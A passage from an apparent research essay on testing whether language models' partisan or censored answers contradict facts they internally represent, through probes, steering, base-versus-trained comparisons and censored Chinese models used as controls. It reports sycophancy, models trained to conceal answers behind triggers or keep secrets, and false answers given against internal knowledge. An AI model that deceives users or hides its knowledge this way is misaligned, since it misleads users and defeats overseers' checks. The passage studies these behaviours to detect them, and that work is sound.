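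In an invented example, one activation is 1 if the speaker would assert a claim and −1 if the speaker would deny it. A second is 1 if the claim matches the statistics the model has learned and −1 if it doesn't. With no persona, the speaker asserts what the statistics show, so true claims are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). A probe trained on these claims could use either activation and be perfectly accurate, so the researcher can't tell from the training data which one it uses. Under the Democratic persona, "unemployment rose" is at (1, −1). A probe that uses the first activation rates this false claim as true, while one that uses the second still rates it as false.

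Trying more probes reduces this uncertainty but can't remove it. A model might encode the fact in a way that no linear probe can read, or at a word the researcher didn't check. It might also not retrieve the fact while playing the persona. The fact would still be stored in the model's parameters, and the model would state it again without the persona.

Finding the correct answer with a new probe doesn't show that the model was using that answer. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along several truth directions and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened this preference, but steering along the direction that worked across all kinds slightly weakened it. That general direction would be the natural choice for detecting overrides.

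If the baseline has shown that the model has learned the unemployment figures, the persona's false answer counts as an override even when the probe's reading matches it. The match only means that this probe detected no sign of the correct figures while the model was giving the false answer.

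## Comparing models before and after preference training

To show that preference training taught a model to favour the people who rated its answers, researchers need to find that it makes more errors that flatter those raters after training than before. The prompts should not assign a persona, because a model that gives a false Democratic answer while playing a Democrat is only following the prompt. Researchers can make this comparison with open models, because developers often publish both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the trained version, which usually has "Instruct" in its name.

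### The same questions, before and after

Suppose the raters were mostly Democrats. The measure to compare is the congenial error difference for Democrats, *E*<sub>D</sub> − *E*<sub>R</sub>, where each subscript gives the party that the false answers favour. The effect of training is

(*E*<sub>D</sub> − *E*<sub>R</sub>)<sub>after</sub> − (*E*<sub>D</sub> − *E*<sub>R</sub>)<sub>before</sub>.

If the two rates are 12% and 10% in the base model and 15% and 5% in the trained model, the difference grows from 2 points to 10, so the effect of preference training is 8 points. Subtracting the base model's difference removes any political lean it learned from its training text.

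Base models are hard to question. Given a question about unemployment in 1988, a base model may continue with more questions, as if writing an exam paper. Random answers also make a political lean look smaller than it is. If a base model leans by 10 points but answers at random half the time, the researcher will measure a lean of only 5. Training that only stopped the random answers would then appear to double the lean.

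Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, got around this by showing every version of a model the same four worked examples before the statement it had to judge. Another option is to compare probabilities instead of generated answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use the fact that, under mild conditions, the change from one model to another is equivalent to training on a hidden reward. Up to a constant that is the same for every answer to a question, this reward is proportional to

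log(*P*<sub>after</sub> / *P*<sub>before</sub>),

where *P* is the probability of an answer. Suppose the base model gives the true unemployment figure a probability of 60% and a false one 20%, and the trained model gives each 45%. The log ratio is 0.81 for the false figure and −0.29 for the true one, a difference of 1.10. Training has therefore tripled the odds of the false figure relative to the true one, even though the model may still state the true one half the time.

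### Which stage, and which lesson

Before preference training, developers usually put the base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on example answers. Many then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate scoring function. Some add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Comparing only the first and last versions can't show which stage caused a change.

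OLMo 3, a family of open models, comes with saved checkpoints from each training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to find which stage introduced a bias towards harmless options. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and jumped at direct preference optimization (DPO). The "Think" version went through the same stages without developing the bias. Its DPO data contrasted strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct data ranked chat replies, so the content of the comparisons seems to matter more than the training method.

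Other traits appear at other stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that an overall measure of bias, not specifically political, rose in a smaller OLMo 3 model from 17.8% to 35.8% at SFT, 46.2% at DPO and 51.5% after the last stage. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions fell by an average of 25% over the whole process, mostly during SFT. Someone who compared only the first and last versions might have wrongly attributed most of that fall to the raters' preferences.

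Models also learn facts during SFT. Du and colleagues found enough factual statements in one SFT data set to build a test from them. The example answers may give the trained model a fact the base model lacked, such as the 1988 unemployment rate, or lead it to represent a partisan falsehood as true. If the data are public, researchers can search them for the test facts.

The lean may also predate all of these stages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested four OLMo 3 checkpoints on 239 policy statements from European voting guides. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later ones on each of eight policy issues, though two of its leanings were not statistically significant. In samples of the training data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining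 set, 6.3 to 1 in the SFT set and 4.5 to 1 in the DPO set. The last ratio doesn't show what DPO rewarded, which depends on how the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones. The statements cover policy opinions, so the results don't show whether the models' factual errors lean the same way.

### Whether the facts survive training

If the trained model's default answer is false, the neutral baseline can no longer show that the model internally represents the truth. The base model's correct answers show only what was stored before preference training, and that training may have altered the stored fact.

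Representations of simple facts seem to survive preference training. Du and colleagues compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on statements about topics such as cities, numbers and translations. They swapped activations between true and false statements, as Marks and Tegmark had, to map where each version stores a fact. The two versions' maps had a correlation of at least 0.98. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the Instruct model, though the reverse often failed, so training had added new representations without disabling the old ones. Truth probes trained on the two versions were also about equally accurate on the Instruct model, with differences of less than 4 points.

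Raters have no reason to prefer a wrong answer about which country a city is in. Preference training puts more pressure on facts that some raters dislike, so the model may not retain them as well.

A shopping experiment comes closer to that situation. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model help customers choose products and told it whether the cheapest one had the feature the customer wanted. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

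| Share of replies claiming the product had the feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The model had no information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the model usually gave the false answer that pleased the customer, even though its prompt contained the correct one. Liang and colleagues also measured the model's belief as the probability it gave each claim in a multiple-choice question. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between that probability and whether the model makes the claim. The index rose by 0.285 with training. They conclude that training reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it confused the model about what was true.

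This is the best evidence that rewarding approval can separate a model's claims from what it represents as true. But the test didn't involve political parties, and the model read the facts from the prompt, which is easier than recalling them. Liang and colleagues also used political prompts, but scored the responses only for rhetoric such as vague qualifiers. Their index would need adapting for partisan facts. If a model stated its beliefs when they suited Democrats and the opposite when they didn't, the two sets of answers could cancel out. The correlation between its beliefs and claims would then be near zero, and the index would classify the model as indifferent to truth when it was consistently partisan.

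### A partisan direction in Llama

Two studies by the political scientist Wendy Tam examine how training affects partisanship inside a model. The first, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), located a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When asked to name the author's party from a single tweet, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A logistic regression probe on its activations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.935 at layer 18 on tweets held out of training. The probe was close to chance in the earliest layers, but its AUROC stayed above 0.92 from layer 14 of 32 onward.

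Tam then steered the model by pushing its layer-18 activations along this direction while it completed 150 prompts. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer coverage for everyone when pushed left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It attributed the second phrase to a real Republican congressman, in what appears to be an invented quotation. Some completions went the wrong way. When pushed left on adding seats to the Supreme Court, the model produced a warning, attributed to Barack Obama, that this would threaten democracy. Removing the direction didn't reliably make the text neutral, so the model probably represents partisanship in other directions too.

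The second study, *The Neutral Mask*, gave both the base and Instruct versions 84 prompts, on topics ranging from abortion to the best way to cook a steak. It measured their layer-18 activations along the same direction, with positive scores on the Republican side.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest partisan score | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest partisan score | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
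| Different features active across all prompts | 706 | 244 |

The "features" are the components that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations. Five of them responded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or arguments for progressive laws. These five features were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model. The base model also often wrote as a partisan, while the Instruct model listed arguments on both sides. When Tam pushed both models along two of the policy features, the base model's text became partisan and the Instruct model's stayed balanced. She concludes that training left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the output.

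"Cut" is probably too strong, since pushing the same Instruct model along the full direction reversed its positions in the first study. The size of the push may explain some of the difference. At the highest strength in the second study, a push along either policy feature moved the partisan score by less than 1.5, compared with 12 for the full direction. The prompt format may also have mattered, because the Instruct model continued an unfinished sentence in the first study but began a new reply in chat format in the second. A chat format could make the model's activations more alike across prompts, which would narrow the range of scores without any change in partisanship. Running both versions of the model in both formats would test this.

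The base model's scores are also hard to interpret. Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model and warns that the scores don't have a partisan meaning in the base model, so their wide spread may partly reflect something other than partisanship. Llama's later training combined SFT with several rounds of DPO, so the comparison can't isolate the influence of raters, and neither study measured the raters' politics.

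### Why a partisan direction is not a suppressed fact

Suppose the partisan direction gives "Unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988" a Democratic score. A model could give it that score whether it represents the claim as true or false, because the score depends on who tends to write such sentences. Even an honest model needs this information to describe what each party says.

Most of the political prompts in *The Neutral Mask* have no correct completion. For example, "Abortion access in America should be" calls for an opinion, so a balanced reply doesn't conceal a fact. The study shows that a model can contain partisan associations that its usual answers don't express, but this is different from showing that its answers override what it internally represents as true.

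The partisan direction could still help test for overrides. If the Instruct model gives a false but politically convenient unemployment figure by default, a researcher can remove the direction from its activations and ask again. If the model then gives the correct figure, it contains that figure, and something along that direction was contributing to the false answer. Removing random directions would again serve as the control.

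### Following an answer through the layers

A model turns its last layer's activations into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. The logit lens applies this final step to earlier layers, to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, used it to study sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. For each answer *x*, they calculated

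score(*x*) = (*l*<sub>x</sub> − *l*<sub>min</sub>) / (*l*<sub>max</sub> − *l*<sub>min</sub>),

where *l*<sub>x</sub> is the answer's logit and the other terms are the lowest and highest logits among the four options. If the logits for A to D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, the scores are 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.5.

Wang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and didn't select them for partisan disagreement. In one condition, the user claimed to believe a randomly chosen wrong answer. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate was 46.6%. Claims of expertise changed a model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 points. Attributing the opinion to someone else ("they believe") lowered the rate by an average of 13.6 points.

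Preference training can't fully explain the models' agreement with the user, because one of the seven models, Pythia, has no instruction-trained version. A base model may repeat a letter it has just read. Some agreement must also be coincidence, since a model guessing at random would match the user a quarter of the time.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. The correct answer pulled ahead in later layers when the prompt left out the user's opinion. The two conditions diverged from about layer 16, and when the prompt included the opinion, the user's answer was dominant by about layer 19 and the correct answer never established a strong lead. The opinion appears to have stopped the correct answer from forming, whereas the paper's title suggests that the model reaches the truth and then overrides it. The user's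 answer could still be an override as defined here, since the model gives the correct answer when nobody offers an opinion. The logit lens can also miss information encoded in an early layer in a form that the final step can't decode.

Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between the two conditions. Replacing activations from the opinion condition with activations from the plain condition reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced it. But they made the swaps at layer 32, the model's last, where hardly any computation remains. Swapping activations there is close to swapping the answers themselves, so it reveals little about where the sycophancy began. Tam had steered at layer 18 to avoid this problem.

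To trace partisan answers this way, researchers would need the logits of the true figure and the politically congenial one when the prompt identifies the asker as a Democrat, as a Republican or not at all. A model also may not give way on facts by the same process as on opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared the two in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In each conversation, a user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, the assistant disagreed, and the user pushed back. Baez and colleagues trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether it then gave in.

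| AUROC | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Words of the reply only, facts | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Words of the reply only, opinions | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. Steering also transferred poorly in Llama, where the direction for opinions changed how often the model gave in on opinions by up to 59 points, but the direction for facts changed it by only 19. The two directions had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Finding the direction that makes Llama accommodate a conservative's view of the minimum wage would therefore give little reason to expect that the same direction controls the unemployment figures it gives.

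The last two rows of the table show that a classifier that saw only the reply's words did almost as well as the probes, especially for Gemma, so the probes may have detected phrases such as "you're right". Baez and colleagues took the activations from the end of the finished reply, which can't show whether the correct fact was present while the answer was forming. GPT-5-mini had written the assistant's first correction, so the experiment didn't establish that Gemma or Llama had learned the fact. The published examples concern the Nile, Christian doctrine, museums and mathematics, not party politics.

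### Reward models, truth and a lean to the left

A leftward shift in a model's answers after preference training is not enough to show that its raters leaned left. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models, the scoring functions used in preference training, to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four data sets, including science questions and basic facts about the world, with no ratings of political answers. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matched topics. The left-leaning statements got higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and data set, and larger models usually leaned further left.

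Fulay and colleagues considered two explanations for the lean but left its cause open. The first was that the truth data contained political content. They found such content in only about 2% of one data set and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that true statements and left-leaning ones share some feature of style. A simple model that uses only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the basic facts, but not consistently on the other three data sets.

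Later work suggests that the reward models' political lean came from their base models. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical, and it was already present in the base models. Ceron and colleagues found 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in a sample of Pythia's training text. However, Pythia's own policy positions were weak, and Christian and colleagues did not measure partisanship or truth. The base model is now the most plausible source of the lean, but this still needs a direct test, such as repeating Fulay and colleagues' training on base models with different political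 leanings.

The result also doesn't show that left-leaning statements are truer. Many of the paired statements were policy positions, and the lean was strong on labour unions but reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

### The missing experiment

To attribute partisan errors to raters, researchers would have to vary the raters' politics and keep everything else the same. The closest study is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings improved on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness by 5 percentage points relative to models trained on conservatives' ratings. Raters' politics can evidently affect a model, but the study didn't test the models on political facts.

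A fuller experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint and train some copies on Democrats' preferences and others on Republicans'. Both groups would rate the same pairs of answers, and none of the pairs would concern the test facts. The researchers would put those facts to every checkpoint. These are two invented sets of results for *E*<sub>D</sub> − *E*<sub>R</sub>, in percentage points:

| | Result A | Result B |
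|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 2 |
| After SFT | 3 | 3 |
| After DPO, Democratic raters | 11 | 11 |
| After DPO, Republican raters | −5 | 10 |

In result A, each group's ratings moved the errors in its own favour by 8 points. In result B, the errors moved in Democrats' favour whichever group did the rating, so the cause must be something the two groups shared, such as the answers they were given to rate or the starting model. A researcher who looked only at the Democratic raters' model couldn't tell these results apart.

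Each group would need several training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning of an OLMo model with three random seeds and got scores of 0.04, 0.35 and 0.02 for bias towards one's own group. With only one run per group, a difference like the one in result A could be due to the random seed alone.

Result A would show that the raters' politics caused the errors, but the models might have come to represent the false answers as true. To test this, the researchers could train a new truth probe at each checkpoint and check whether the model trained on Democrats' ratings still gives the right figures when a Republican asks.

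## Trying the tests where the suppressed facts are known

If a researcher applies an accuracy prompt and a truth probe to a model's partisan errors and finds no sign of an override, the model may have no overrides, or the tests may be unable to detect them. To find out which, she needs to try the tests on a positive control, a model that demonstrably represents the correct answers while giving false ones. If the tests miss the overrides in that model, finding none in the answers about unemployment figures is weak evidence that there are none.

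Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% probability that a model's answers override what it represents as true, and her test has a 5% false positive rate. If the test detects 90% of real overrides, a negative result lowers that probability to about 10%. If it detects only 20%, the same result lowers it to about 46%. She can't know which kind of test she has without a positive control, meaning a model known to suppress particular facts.

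### Hidden facts and missing facts

She also needs a negative control, because a test that reported hidden knowledge everywhere would pass the positive one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses both. The method presents a multiple-choice question and records the activations *x* at the end of each option. From questions the model is known to answer correctly, it computes the direction

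*w* = average of (*x*<sub>correct</sub> − mean of *x*<sub>wrong</sub>).

On a new question, the option that scores highest along *w* counts as the one the model recognises. Dingeto trained a Gemma model to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. The method picked the correct option for 85% of the questions whose answers the model was concealing, compared with 30% of those it had never been able to answer. When a different kind of training removed the knowledge, the method's accuracy fell to about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

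Dingeto's models concealed answers because someone had told or trained them to. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) likewise built three families of models that keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Models like these can be poor controls. Cooney surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. One model, trained to treat the user as female and conceal it, assumed a male user 23% of the time on new tasks. If a lie detector finds nothing in such a model, the model may not have been lying.

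### Censorship as a ready-made control

Models from Chinese developers provide a more natural control. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Chinese law requires developers to restrict political content, and they do so in training and through filters on their online services. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 generative AI services had registered with China's internet regulator by November 2025, which is required before a public launch. Researchers can download many of the models and run them without the online filters, so any remaining censorship is in the model itself.

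In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. These differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain them. But Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove regulation caused the differences.

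The useful models for these tests are the ones that answer falsely, because a refusal isn't an override. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 4 of 16 pointed political prompts in Chinese. Two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an AI judge gave their answers the highest possible score for repeating the official narrative.

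A model could also give a false answer because that is what it learned. Frank found that another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered 32 sensitive prompts accurately in English but refused some of the same topics in Chinese, which looks like suppression. But Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on AI models and Chinese censorship, reports that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. This may be because Chinese training text contains more of the official account. To use a censored model as a positive control, researchers therefore have to show that it internally represents the particular facts its answers contradict.

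### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) chose 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, 80 on each topic. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (false) to 100 (accurate), with refusals scored 50. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, subject to limits on the number per topic. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

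Refusals scored 50, which favoured questions that the model answers falsely over ones it declines to answer. That suits a positive control, but the error rates below therefore don't show how often these models give false answers about Chinese politics in general.

The reference facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model of roughly similar ability that discusses these topics freely. It answered each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims, and Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, checked them. Casademunt and colleagues removed duplicates and kept claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question.

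One question is why the police detained the writer Liu Xiaobo in 2008. Its facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto. Other items are closer to interpretation, such as the claim that public suspicion deepened because there was no transparent investigation into a 2019 incident in the Hong Kong metro. American models supplied and checked all the facts, so any errors the models share would remain.

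The censored models then answered each question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash identified refusals, rated the accuracy of the other answers, and marked each reference fact as mentioned, absent or contradicted. A fact counts as uncovered if more of the ten answers mention it than contradict it. This standard is generous, since one correct mention is enough if the other nine answers omit the fact.

### An honesty prompt, examples and fine-tuning

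Most of the experiments used Qwen3-32B and a smaller relative, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Casademunt and colleagues tried many ways of drawing out the facts, and three are closest to the tests for partisan overrides. The first was a prompt that asked the model to be truthful but didn't promise payment, which had done little for accuracy in other experiments. The second added 16 earlier exchanges to the conversation, in which the same model had correctly answered questions about common misconceptions. The third was to fine-tune the models on dialogues in which an assistant honestly assesses its previous reply. None of this material was about the censored topics.

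| Facts over ten answers | Qwen3-32B: uncovered | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: uncovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Honesty prompt | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Truthful examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

The remaining facts either never came up or came up without a clear balance either way. GPT-4.1-mini, scored the same way, uncovered 97.8% of the facts and contradicted 0.8%.

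The rise from 26% to 73% for the smaller model is the most striking result, but it isn't typical. Qwen3-32B stated more than two-thirds of the facts when Casademunt and colleagues simply asked ten times, so asking repeatedly is a fairly good way to find suppressed knowledge in that model. Fine-tuning added fewer than nine points.

The honesty prompt, the closest equivalent of the accuracy prompts used to study partisan answers, failed on the smaller model. The share of single answers containing a falsehood fell from 45% to 36%, but refusals rose from 18% to 35%, and over ten answers the model revealed almost no additional facts. A researcher with only this prompt would have concluded that the model lacked most of the facts, yet after fine-tuning it could state nearly three-quarters of them. This is the best available evidence that an accuracy prompt can fail to draw out facts a model has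 learned.

Truthful examples also increased the share of facts uncovered in much larger models, from 26% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1, from 41% to 87% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 40% to 67% for Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the falsehoods from any model.

Intervening on activations can also damage the facts a test is trying to recover, which makes a failure harder to interpret. Frank suppressed the internal signal for politically sensitive content in four models. Three then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, but Qwen3-8B named the wrong event in 39% of its answers, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the signal seems to have been entangled with the representation of the facts. If removing a partisan direction doesn't make a model give the right unemployment figure, the removal may have damaged the model's representation of that figure.

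### Were the contradicted facts known?

Casademunt and colleagues argue that the facts must have come from the models, because neither the examples nor the fine-tuning data contained them. The argument is sound for specific details, since a model is unlikely to guess that Charter 77 inspired Charter 08. But a model made more willing to criticise the Chinese government might guess that the police detained protesters. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since contradictions fell as the number of facts rose.

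For an override, the model must hold the same fact that it contradicts. Casademunt and colleagues report only totals, but the totals set a minimum. Without intervention, DeepSeek-R1 mostly contradicted 24.8% of the facts. With truthful examples, it failed to uncover only 8.0%. Even if every one of those was a fact it had contradicted before, at least

24.8% − 8.0% = 16.8%

of the facts went from contradicted to uncovered. That is about two-thirds of the facts the model had been contradicting. The same calculation gives at least 39% for Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning. Sampling error could move these figures by several points, and a single lucky mention can count as uncovering a fact. But they make it hard to deny that many of the false answers were overrides, with the Chinese government as the group they favour.

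### More truth without more honesty

Casademunt and colleagues ran controls that provide evidence against the idea that the examples and the fine-tuning worked by making the models more inclined to be honest. When they filled the conversation with random chat exchanges instead of truthful answers to factual questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy still rose noticeably. They suggest that censorship training may weaken after several turns of conversation. A long context can also change a probe's reading, so adding examples before taking the reading changes two things at once.

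Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers with no particular emphasis on honesty, also made the models more truthful on the ten tuning questions. The benefit disappeared when Casademunt and colleagues kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones from DeepSeek, a Chinese model. This is evidence against the idea that any further training weakens the censorship. They suggest the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values.

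If so, the models may have switched from defending the Chinese government to opposing it, which is closer to adopting a new persona than to becoming honest. The 90 questions can't distinguish these explanations. The true answer to nearly all of them is unwelcome to the government, so anything that makes a model more critical of Beijing will also make its answers to them more accurate. A better set would include false accusations against the government, which an honest model would reject and a merely hostile one might accept.

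None of this weakens the evidence of latent knowledge, because the facts came from the model regardless of what elicited them. But it limits what a researcher can conclude about why an accuracy prompt works, which is another reason to include a placebo.

### Models as judges of their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false answers. In one version, the model judged its answer as if another model had written it. In the other, the researchers followed up by asking the model whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. The table shows how often each method flagged an answer as false.

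| Share of answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: untruthful | Qwen3-32B: truthful | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Asked about its own answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers not flagged. When the prompt attributed the answers to someone else, balanced accuracy was 86% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model, compared with 92% and 96% for the uncensored judge. When asked about its own answer, the smaller model admitted fault more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, and its balanced accuracy was 34%. The smaller model's accuracy on the same answers therefore depended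 heavily on whose answers the prompt said they were.

The smaller model's results for truthful answers are imprecise. Judging from the percentages, it seems to have given only about 31 of them, so each one shifts the results by about three percentage points.

The labels also make the task easier than detecting overrides. An answer counted as untruthful if it had a low accuracy rating and mentioned no more than half the facts, even if it contradicted none of them. When the model judged answers as if someone else had written them, it also had to check for bias and evasion. It could therefore flag a vague answer or official rhetoric without having any information about what had happened.

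This method is still worth trying on partisan questions because it takes little effort. In a fresh conversation, a researcher can show the model its own false answer about unemployment, attribute the answer to another model, and ask whether it is accurate. The model rejecting the figure and supplying the right one would be good evidence of latent knowledge. Asking for the correction matters because a model can reject a figure just for sounding partisan.

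### Probes trained on unrelated statements

The probe in the table had a balanced accuracy of 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on 306 pairs of texts on subjects unrelated to Chinese politics. Both texts in a pair contained the same true statement, one after an instruction to be accurate and the other after an instruction to be inaccurate. The researchers take the probe's success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

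That conclusion goes too far. The training labels recorded which instruction the model had received, and the statement was true under both instructions. The chosen probes had AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.53 on a benchmark of common misconceptions, and about 0.55, close to chance, on answers to the ten tuning questions. Because they barely separate true answers from false ones elsewhere, they may be responding to the tone of official statements. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe also flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers on the censored topics.

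Newer probes do much better on the same questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on 163,016 conversations and applied them to five Qwen3.5 models and Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They added a question about whether the answer had been truthful and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no". Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

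To get clear labels, however, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept an answer only if an AI judge's confidence that it contained a falsehood was above 90% or below 10%. This excluded 81% to 92% of answers, depending on the model, and left the easiest cases. The judge put only 3.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers in the deceptive group, whereas Casademunt and colleagues found that 44% of that model's answers to the same questions contradicted at least one fact. Frank found that AI judges detect political evasion two to three times as often as human raters do, so at least some labels need to be checked by hand.

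Probes with high AUROCs also differed widely in how many deceptive answers they caught. On Kimi K3, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest answers, the two most elaborate probes caught every deceptive answer and flagged no honest ones. The linear probes caught only 17% of the deceptive answers.

These comparisons all set false answers against true ones, but a test for overrides has to distinguish overrides from sincere mistakes. Researchers could split the censored models' false answers into those where the model stated the correct fact under some other condition and those where it never did, then compare the probe's scores for the two groups. Al Zami and colleagues made a similar comparison with identically worded denials.

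### From Beijing to Washington

Much of the procedure carries over to American partisan questions. Researchers can ask each question many times, pool the answers for each fact, and try several ways of eliciting the truth. They can include unrelated examples and ordinary fine-tuning as placebos. They can also run all their tests on a censored model first. If an accuracy prompt and a truth probe both fail to detect where that model's answers about Tiananmen differ from what it represents as true, a negative result on American unemployment figures deserves little weight.

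Passing that check is less informative. Censorship deliberately targets particular subjects, and the developers have a legal reason to apply it consistently. The core facts are well documented, and a false answer usually contradicts them outright. If raters' politics affect a model's answers about American politics, the influence is probably spread over many subjects, mixed with instructions to be accurate, and partly cancelled by raters who disagree. It might only occasionally turn a correct answer into a false one.

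When overrides are rarer, a larger share of the answers a test flags are ordinary mistakes. The smaller Qwen model's probe flagged 69% of untruthful answers and 3% of truthful ones. This example assumes it flags overrides at the first rate and sincere mistakes at the second. If half of 1,000 false answers are overrides, it will correctly flag about 344 and wrongly flag 16. If only 5% are overrides, it will correctly flag about 34 and wrongly flag 30, so nearly half of the apparent overrides will be ordinary mistakes.

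The errors also differ in direction. Nearly all the falsehoods in the Chinese set favour one government, so there is no matching group of falsehoods that hurt it, and nobody can calculate a congenial error difference. Frank paired each Chinese topic with a Western one, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, and the models discussed the Western events neutrally. This shows that the slant is specific to China, but a test of partisanship needs false answers that favour each party.

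A control closer to the partisan case would deliberately train a weak political bias into a model. Researchers could take a model that has reliably learned a set of economic figures and train it on comparisons in which a false answer that favors Democrats is preferred 60% of the time. They could train other copies at 55% and 75%, and a matching set that favors Republicans. After checking that each copy still represents the correct figures, they could find the weakest bias their tests detect. A negative result on an ordinary model would then rule out overrides above that strength.

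## Judging whether an answer overrides knowledge: a worked example

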